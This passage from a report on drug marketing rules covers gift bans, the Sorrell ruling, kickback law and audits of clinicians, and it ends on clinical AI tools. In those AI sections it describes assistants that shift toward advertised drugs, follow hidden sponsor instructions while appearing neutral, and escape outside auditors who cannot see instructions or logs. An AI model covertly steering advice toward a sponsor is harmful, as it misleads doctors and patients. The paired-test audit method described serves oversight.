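(5.9 − 7.4) − (9.1 − 8.3) = −2.3 percentage points

King and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.44, a much larger effect than the 0.71 calculated from these raw figures. The confidence interval, 0.22 to 0.88, includes both. The odds ratio for the antipsychotic Invega was even lower, at 0.25, but only 102 doctors in the sample prescribed it. The effect for the antidepressant Pristiq (desvenlafaxine) was not significant.

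*Gifts and influence* (King and Bearman, 2017) compared states using 189 million psychiatric prescriptions from 2005 to 2009. The table gives the odds that a doctor prescribed a new drug in a given month of its first year, relative to the odds in states with no marketing rules.

| New drug | Gift ban and public register | Gift limits | Non-public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyvanse | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
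| Cymbalta | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Invega | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Pristiq | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

King and Bearman conclude that gift bans and limits work better than disclosure alone. That ranking is plausible, but the estimated effect sizes are doubtful. Only Minnesota and Vermont had gift bans, and both also published doctors' names, so the study cannot separate the effect of the ban from the effect of publishing names. The disclosure states did not put named records online, so their results are not a fair test of public registers like the one in Massachusetts.

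The figures for gift limits also give reason for doubt. California and Nevada only required companies to follow the industry's own code, which still allowed meals at educational presentations. A rule this mild is unlikely to have cut the odds of prescribing by about a third. Doctors in these states probably differed from doctors elsewhere in other ways, and the same could be true of doctors in Minnesota and Vermont.

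King and Bearman tested whether political climate explained the results by looking at Colorado, where the legislature passed a disclosure law in 2006 but the governor vetoed it. If it did, Colorado's doctors should also have prescribed less of the new drugs, and they did not clearly do so. The one before-and-after result comes from Vermont. When the state banned all gifts in 2009, including food, prescribing of Invega fell by half and did not recover. This is more convincing than the comparison between states, though it covers only one drug in one small state.

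### Institutions that choose their own rules

A medical center that bans free lunches may already employ doctors who distrust drug companies, or it may start encouraging generics in the same year. Larkin and colleagues compared each center with its own past, which accounts for doctors' existing attitudes but not for a generics campaign that began at the same time as the ban.

Such campaigns are unlikely to explain everything, because they would have had to coincide with new rules at many centers in different years. The eight centers with weaker rules had also chosen to act, yet little changed at seven of them. Many of the medical schools in the 2013 study had restricted gifts because state law or military regulations required it, so their policies did not simply reflect a sceptical faculty. Larkin says his study cannot definitively prove cause.

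### Whether bans keep good drugs from patients

The restrictions seem to reduce prescribing of new drugs in general, including useful ones. King and Bearman considered Vyvanse and Cymbalta real improvements because Vyvanse lasted longer and was harder to abuse than older stimulants, and Cymbalta could also treat nerve pain. Invega and Pristiq were closely related to existing drugs and offered little or nothing new. An ideal rule would have reduced prescribing of only Invega and Pristiq, but gift bans were associated with lower odds of prescribing all four drugs, and the reduction was larger for Vyvanse than for Invega. In the medical school study, the rules reduced prescribing of Vyvanse but not Pristiq.

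*Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, likewise found lower and slower uptake where rules restricted marketing, especially in primary care. How much this harms patients depends on the drugs. King and Bearman cite an estimate that more than 90% of newly approved drugs offer little or no advantage over existing ones. If that is right, waiting usually does patients little or no harm, but it could matter a great deal for the exceptions.

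Colleagues may make up for some of the lost information. In King and Bearman's model, a doctor in a state with a gift ban writes 5.2 prescriptions for Cymbalta in the drug's first year if no peers prescribe it, and 10.2 if peers prescribe it heavily. In a state without rules, the doctor writes about nine either way. Peers had no such effect for Invega or Pristiq, which suggests that doctors mostly passed on favorable information about drugs that deserved it. But only about 8% of prescribers had an identifiable peer in the data, and most doctors' peers would not have been heavy prescribers.

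DeJong and Dudley, in an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News (2017), warn that restricting sales visits is risky if nothing replaces the education they provide. Academic detailing is the obvious replacement, and trials show it can change prescribing. A hospital that bans sales visits could fund some academic detailing, particularly for the few new drugs that are much better than the old ones.

### Whether promotion moves elsewhere

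Companies do not seem to have shifted their visits from the strict hospitals to doctors nearby. Two of the studies of meals and visits relied on the opposite pattern, in which strict hospital rules also reduced contact with independent doctors nearby. But payments can change form, as in Massachusetts, where consulting payments rose while meals fell.

Promotion has since spread to channels that these policies did not cover. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a scoping review, reports that companies combine visits with digital contact, although it describes the personal relationship as still the main influence. Larkin and colleagues' data end in 2012. If a hospital barred representatives from its wards at that time, its doctors could now receive drug advertisements on their phones without anyone breaking the policy.

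### The attempt to cut off the data

New Hampshire, Maine and Vermont tried to make sales visits less effective by limiting the sale and use of records showing what individual doctors prescribed. The data companies sued. As the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* explains, one federal appeals court upheld the New Hampshire and Maine laws, treating the records as a commodity. Another court struck down Vermont's law as a restriction on speech.

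In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court settled the conflict against Vermont by six votes to three. The majority objected that the law singled out one kind of speech, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug companies. Pharmacies could not sell the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but researchers, insurers, journalists and the state could still use them. The Court compared the law to one barring trade magazines from buying ink.

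Vermont then had to justify the restriction, and the Court rejected each of its reasons. The law did little to protect doctors' privacy, because it let almost anyone except marketers obtain the records. Doctors who felt harassed could refuse to see representatives. Vermont also wanted to lower drug costs, but it tried to do so by making truthful speech less persuasive. Justice Kennedy wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it", and Vermont had not argued that the representatives' claims were false or misleading.

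Justice Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, would have upheld the Vermont law, which he saw as an ordinary commercial regulation that only deprived companies of data for better sales messages. Hunton & Williams, the firm that represented IMS Health, predicted in *Supreme Court Strikes Down Vermont Prescriber Privacy Law* that the ruling would probably prevent similar laws across the country.

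It is unclear how much the laws would have changed prescribing. In Newham and Valente's study, companies with access to doctors' prescribing data spent only slightly more on the most responsive doctors than on the least responsive, so losing the data might have affected their marketing less than Vermont hoped.

### What the ruling means for tailored AI promotion

Vermont's legislature had complained that the data let representatives tailor their presentations to each doctor's style, preferences and attitudes. AI companies now sell a similar service. A state law that barred only drug companies from using doctors' data to personalize AI messages would probably fail for the same reason Vermont's did.

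The Court said that a law allowing disclosure of the records only in a few narrow circumstances would be a different case, which leaves room for other approaches. A state could, for example, forbid clinical software companies to share doctors' questions with almost anyone, whatever the purpose. But researchers need such data too, and most of the evidence on drug marketing comes from prescription records that a strict privacy law might have made unavailable.

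States also have more freedom to regulate commercial speech when it is misleading. It would be hard to restrict a drug company's chatbot that identifies itself and makes accurate claims, but much easier to restrict an assistant that presents itself as neutral while following a sponsor's instructions, because the doctor is mistaken about whose advice it is.

The First Amendment limits governments, so it does not stop a private hospital from refusing tailored advertising in its software. The Supreme Court relied on doctors' freedom to turn drug representatives away.

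Losing the power to ban tailored advice may not matter much. In the political persuasion experiments, information about the participant added very little to the persuasive effect. A rule against paying for biased advice would address a larger problem than a rule against tailoring it.

### Rules for advertising in clinical AI

In a June 2026 JAMA viewpoint, the physician Nina Singh and the legal scholar Michelle Mello proposed rules for clinical AI tools that carry advertising. Populer's *AI Powered CDS in Medicine* lists clear separation of ads from answers, transparent labels, strict limits on targeting ads by question, and ongoing oversight by health systems and professional organizations.

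Keeping advertisements away from the model is the most important of these rules, because an advertisement cannot influence a model that never receives it. Labeling them is weaker protection, judging by the results for "Sponsored" tags in the book experiment.

Limits on targeting advertisements by question would reduce how often doctors see an advertisement while making a related decision. Suppose doctors ask a tool 10,000 questions, 200 of them about blood thinners, and a company buys 500 advertisements for its blood thinner. If the tool places the advertisements at random, about ten will appear beside a question about blood thinners, compared with all 200 if the company can choose the questions.

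The rule would need to cover targeting by the doctor's specialty and the patient's record as well as by the question. If cardiologists ask 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, including 100 of those about blood thinners, a company that showed its 500 advertisements only to them would still reach about 50 relevant questions. Targeting by patient record could be even more precise. A government that imposed such limits on drug advertisers alone might face the same objection as Vermont, so hospitals and professional organizations may be better placed to adopt them.

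Hospitals have particular reason to act because the US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate these tools, according to a news report circulated by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). Their purchasing contracts could ban drug advertising in the hospital's version, keep sponsored text out of the model's input and forbid using doctors' questions or patients' records for marketing. The evidence from the 19 medical centers suggests adding penalties, such as a refund or the right to cancel. EBSCO, which sells a competing product, also objects to advertisements beside material that earns doctors continuing education credit. Contracts could ban those too.

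Purchasing terms leave a gap because doctors can use the free version without going through the hospital, as many at Mount Sinai did. A hospital could partly close it by making its own version more useful, for example by connecting it to patient records, and by applying its gift policy to outside tools that carry drug advertising. Doctors in small practices would have neither protection.

Subscriptions would remove the need for advertising, but Singh and Mello recognize that advertising gives clinicians access to tools their institutions do not subscribe to. Subscriptions may cost less than advertising adds to drug spending. A subscription at $20 a month would cost $240 a year. If advertisements in a free tool moved just one of a doctor's patients to a brand that cost $30 a month more than an equally good generic, they would add $360 a year. The doctor would pay for the subscription while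 the insurer saved on the drug, so insurers might have reason to subsidize the subscription. Subscriptions would not correct a bias toward famous brands that a model had already learned from its training data.

### Kickback law

The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay or receive anything of value in return for ordering or recommending products that a federal health program pays for. The free-speech objection to Vermont's law applies less to this statute, because it regulates payments. The statute also covers payments to someone who recommends a drug without prescribing it, as in the Practice Fusion case.

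A drug company that paid an AI company to make its assistant favor a drug would be doing much the same thing as Practice Fusion's sponsor, and using a chatbot instead of an alert should make no legal difference. A drug company that gave doctors free AI subscriptions would also be taking a legal risk. Several federal appeals courts have held that a payment can be illegal if even one of its purposes is to generate business, so the company could not defend the gift just by showing that the software was useful.

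Ordinary advertising is harder to classify under the anti-kickback statute. A company that pays a flat fee for a clearly labeled banner is buying space, and the tool doesn't recommend its product. A fee that rose with the number of prescriptions would look much more like a kickback. No court appears to have decided how the statute applies to advertising in an AI assistant.

The law is weakest when an advertisement changes a model's answers without anyone intending it. In the Mount Sinai experiment, the models shifted toward the advertised drug although nobody had told them to. A prosecutor would struggle to prove a knowing and willful violation in a similar case, but the case would be stronger if the AI company had tested its product, found the effect and kept selling the advertising. The law also does not apply to prescriptions paid for entirely by private insurers or patients, so a sponsor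 could influence many of them without breaking this particular law.

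## Audits, feedback and enforcement

A ban on paying for biased advice is hard to enforce unless someone can detect the bias. An auditor can examine doctors' prescriptions, a drug company's promotion or an AI tool's answers. Researchers have tested audits of doctors in hundreds of randomized trials, but there is much less evidence on audits of companies. Audits of AI tools for sponsors' influence have barely begun.

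### Letters to heavy prescribers

Medicare has tested whether warning letters reduce prescribing of quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to older people for agitation or poor sleep despite its risks for people with dementia. The trial, whose main results Sacarny and colleagues published in 2018, covered 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the drug heavily. Medicare sent three warning letters to 2,527 of them, chosen at random, and a placebo letter on an unrelated subject to the other 2,528. The warnings told doctors that they prescribed far more quetiapine than their peers and that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing.

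The placebo group was necessary because unusually heavy prescribers tend to prescribe less the next year anyway. Suppose a doctor normally writes 100 quetiapine prescriptions a year but wrote 130 one year, so Medicare put her on its list. If she then went back to 100, a before-and-after comparison would show a 23% drop even if the letter had no effect.

Doctors who received the warnings prescribed less quetiapine than the placebo group, and the difference lasted long after the final letter. *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* examined the trial doctors' patients with dementia, including 22,333 in nursing homes and 70,541 living in the community at the start. It found that the warned doctors' patients used less quetiapine in both settings, with no detectable worsening of their health.

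That result is reassuring, but it is an average over many patients who never took the drug. Nursing home patients initially averaged 12.3 days of quetiapine per quarter. If the letters had cut this by a tenth, the average patient would have taken it for about one day less per quarter, and harm to the few who stopped completely could be too small to detect in the average.

An earlier Medicare letter also told doctors that they prescribed far more controlled substances, which include opioids, than their peers, but it had no detectable effect. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviewed seven randomized studies of such comparisons, and only four found an improvement.

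The quetiapine letters probably worked better because they were more forceful. Medicare sent three instead of one, and a doctor has more to worry about when told that Medicare is reviewing her prescribing than when told only that it is unusual. But the drugs also differed, and patients who depend on an opioid may resist a change more than those who take quetiapine to sleep. The two trials cannot show which difference mattered.

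### Feedback more generally

Audit and feedback means measuring professionals' performance, comparing it with a standard and telling them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviewed 292 randomized studies found in searches up to June 2020. Nearly half concerned prescribing. The median improvement in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, for example from 60% of decisions to about 63%. The middle half of results fell between 0 and 8.6 points.

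Cochrane's pooled average for feedback was higher than the median, at 6.2 points (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The average gave more weight to larger samples, and some programs worked far better than the median. Academic detailing had a median effect of 4.8 points on prescribing, between the median and average for feedback. Many feedback programs also included training or reminders, so feedback alone may achieve less. In addition, 39% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

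Feedback had larger effects when doctors' initial performance was low and when it covered the individual doctor instead of a team. Comparing doctors with top performers, involving a colleague they knew, and giving them a specific plan also helped. Comparing them with the average of all their peers made no clear difference. Repeated feedback had smaller effects, which seems to conflict with the idea that three letters worked better than one. However, these findings mostly come from comparing different studies, and organizers may repeat feedback where the problem is hardest to fix.

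Doctors also have to read the feedback, as the title of *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features* suggests. The trial it describes gave nursing home doctors reports on their antipsychotic and benzodiazepine prescribing. Among the 33 who answered a questionnaire, doctors compared with the top quarter were less likely than those compared with the median to think their colleagues were adjusting prescriptions properly. A demanding target may therefore leave doctors less convinced that others are meeting it.

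Comparing doctors with their peers would miss much of the influence a widely used AI tool could have. If a sponsored tool raised every doctor's use of a drug from 20% to 21%, the peer average would rise too, and no doctor would stand out. An auditor would need a comparison unaffected by the sponsorship, such as similar doctors who do not use the tool, or the same doctors before the sponsorship began.

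### Whether penalties change companies

The 31 federal settlements over off-label promotion that Shapiro's study mentions cost drug companies more than $12 billion, or about $390 million each. Whether such a penalty deters a company depends on what the company expects to gain and how likely it is to get caught. Breaking the rules pays, on average, if

G > q × F

where G is the extra profit, q is the probability of a penalty and F is its size. If a campaign brought in $600 million and had a 40% chance of leading to a $390 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $156 million. The company would come out ahead even if the penalty were certain.

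This example uses an invented profit and probability, so it does not show that companies treat settlements as a business expense. Repeat cases suggest that some penalties were too weak. Pfizer subsidiaries pleaded guilty over off-label promotion in 2004 and again in 2009, although some of the conduct in the second case began before the first plea. By contrast, the software company Practice Fusion agreed to pay far more than the nearly $1 million it had sought for the opioid alert, so a similar deal would make sense only to a company that did not expect to get caught.

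It is hard to tell whether a settlement changed prescribing. Investigations take years, and a company may stop the promotion long before it settles. The drug may also lose its patent or attract bad publicity in the meantime. Any of these could explain a fall in prescriptions after the settlement. Researchers could learn more by checking in Open Payments whether the company bought doctors fewer meals to promote the drug once the investigation became public, and by comparing the drug's prescriptions with those for similar drugs.

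Settlements often come with a corporate integrity agreement, under which a company trains its staff, pays for outside reviews and reports to the US health department's inspector general, usually for five years. These agreements change what companies have to document, but their effect on what representatives say or what doctors prescribe is much less clear. The French charter for sales visits failed partly because it was hard to supervise, and an outside reviewer who checks training records would face the same problem.

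Warning letters are a milder measure. In them, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells a company that a particular promotion is misleading and asks it to stop. The company can withdraw the material, but by then many doctors may have seen it. With AI-written promotion, each doctor could receive a different message, so withdrawing one would achieve little unless the company also changed the instructions that produced it.

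There is no good evidence on the effects of any of these measures. Regulators do not choose companies at random, and the companies they pursue may promote their drugs more or less aggressively than others do.

Medicare has begun to enforce rules against AI vendors in WISeR, a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the oversight of clinical AI, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the pilot's six vendors in the first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned of the demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

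In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The result looks suspicious because the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, but the AI may have been referring doubtful cases to reviewers, so their approvals don't necessarily mean that it made errors.

### How to test a tool for a sponsor's influence

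The paired test is the most direct way to check whether a sponsor's material changes an AI tool's advice. Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai used a version of it to study drug advertisements. A full test would have six steps:

1. Doctors write cases in which several drugs would be reasonable, and independent experts confirm this.
2. The auditor prepares one version of each case without promotion and another with the sponsor's material. A third version, with neutral text of the same length, shows whether any extra text would change the answer.
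3. The auditor repeats the test with a different drug as the sponsor's, in case the model responds to some drugs' advertising more than others'.
4. The auditor runs every version many times, each in a new conversation and in random order.
5. Someone who does not know which version produced an answer records which drug it recommends. They should also record how much space and how many warnings each drug gets, because the book experiment showed that a model can steer people through both.
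6. For each case, the auditor subtracts the share of answers recommending the sponsor's drug without the material from the share with it, then averages the differences.

Suppose the test has two cases. In one, the share rises from 30% to 50%, and in the other it stays at 40%. The average effect is 10 percentage points, all from the first case. An auditor should therefore report the results for each case as well as the average.

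Adding cases usually improves the estimate more than adding runs. The table assumes the model picks the sponsor's drug about 35% of the time and the true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column is the standard error. The true average usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Cases | Runs of each version | Total answers, two versions | Standard error |
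|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 300 | 6.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 200 | 20,000 | 2.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

Collecting 2,000 answers on 200 cases gives a more precise result than collecting 20,000 answers on 50 cases. But doctors have to spend time writing the extra cases, while extra runs need only more computing.

### What an outside auditor cannot see

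The paired test measures only the influence that the auditor switches on and off. Suppose a company's hidden instructions, present in every conversation, raise the rate at which a model recommends a drug from 35% to 60%. If the auditor then adds an advertisement and the rate rises to 62%, the test will measure the advertisement's effect of two points but miss the 25 points from the instructions. The same problem arises if a company trained the model to favor the drug, or if the model already tends to recommend a famous brand.

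Outside auditors have difficulty testing live advertisements because they do not control when the advertisements appear. If a tool shows them on 5% of questions, an auditor would need to ask about 4,000 questions to collect 200 answers with advertising. Even then, the questions that triggered advertisements might differ from the rest. A company could also target cardiologists in one region with advertisements that an auditor's test account might never receive.

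Without the tool's logs, an auditor cannot tell which questions doctors ask or what other text the model received with each one. The auditor also cannot match the advice to later prescriptions, and so cannot calculate a pass-through rate from the answers alone.

A hospital with enough bargaining power could solve much of this by requiring the vendor to run the real product on the same cases with sponsorship on and off. The vendor would also have to keep the full text sent to the model, including the instructions. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the tested version was the one doctors used.

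### An audit of 41 models

Outsiders can audit models with ordinary access. In *Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues tested what 41 models from eight developers recommended for mental health problems. They wrote 19 cases, each in the words of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and followed each version with five different questions. They ran the resulting 285 prompts three times on every model and collected 35,055 answers.

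This paired test varied who was asking and included no sponsor's material. The clearest example is lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse), a stimulant and the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. The table shows how often models recommended it.

| Question | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

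The wording of the question had little effect on clinicians but a large effect on patients. A company could exploit this without changing any answers, by having its chatbot suggest that patients ask about medication.

The question also affected how well the models' advice matched their ratings of the treatments. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated possible treatments as first choices for the same cases. When the question asked about a particular type of treatment, 136 of the 777 commonly recommended options had a negative average rating, compared with 8 of 239 for the open question. Many of the negatively rated options were reasonable second choices, and the answers usually presented them that way. For example, 539 of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine for anxiety included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that it was not a first choice.

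Some results look like the effects of marketing. Answers that named lisdexamfetamine used the brand name Vyvanse 67% of the time for clinicians and 85% for everyone else. Models recommended the apps Headspace and Calm in every case, including one about ordinary stress. Flathers and colleagues point out that their study design cannot separate marketing from other causes, such as how often a product appears in training data or a tendency to use familiar names with the public.

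The comparison between clinicians and patients is flawed because the clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the patient's version named it in at most seven. Some of the gap may therefore reflect better information rather than who was asking. Three runs are also too few to judge one model on one case, since a model that recommends a drug half the time would recommend it in all three runs about one time in eight.

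The audit also could not show what doctors see in a finished product, because Flathers and colleagues sent the questions directly to the models, with no company instructions. Only five of the models had a fixed, dated version, so developers may have changed some of the others since. The answers are still a useful baseline, because auditors could compare later tests with them and investigate any sudden rise in recommendations for one brand.

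### US transparency rules and the 2026 rollback

US rules briefly required some clinical software to reveal who had paid for it. They apply to patient record software with federal certification, which hospitals need for some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, any of this software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic, these cover who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

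The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification program, has removed both AI requirements in a rule known as HTI-5. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's auditors. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule drops only 14 and revises seven, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

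ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information and that the paperwork discouraged investment. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the estimated savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. Most public comments on the AI requirements opposed removing them. The California Department of Justice (2026) called the plan a step backwards for accountability.

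Low use by clinicians is a weak reason to drop the requirement. A doctor treating a patient has no time to study a tool's training data, but a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the tool does, and its decision can affect thousands of doctors.

The old rule would still have given little protection against sponsored advice. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the rule applied only to tools that the record company supplied as part of its certified product. A chatbot in a separate browser window was therefore outside it. Practice Fusion's opioid alert followed preset criteria instead of making a prediction, so the 31 attributes would not have covered it either. A statement of who funded a tool's development also might not reveal who advertises on it now.

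### Who may inspect these tools

No single US agency routinely checks clinical AI for commercial bias.

| Inspector | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Software that counts as a medical device | Many decision-support tools do not |
| Federal prosecutors | Internal records, payments and messages | They usually need a suspected crime first |
| Medicare | AI vendors working for its own programs | It does not buy most hospitals' software |
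| Hospitals | Whatever their contracts allow | Small practices have little bargaining power |
| Outside researchers | Answers from public versions | They cannot see instructions or logs |

The FDA's role may grow. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 on the risks and promise of generative AI in patient care. But the paper is a request for comments and creates no duties for companies, and a tool could pass a safety review while still favoring one drug over others that are equally safe.

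Hospitals can act sooner through their purchase contracts. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into these contracts and requiring an update whenever the model changes. To catch commercial bias, a contract should also require the names of current sponsors, access to the tool's instructions and logs, and a paired test before each major update. Large hospital systems could publish their results, which would help small practices that cannot demand such terms.
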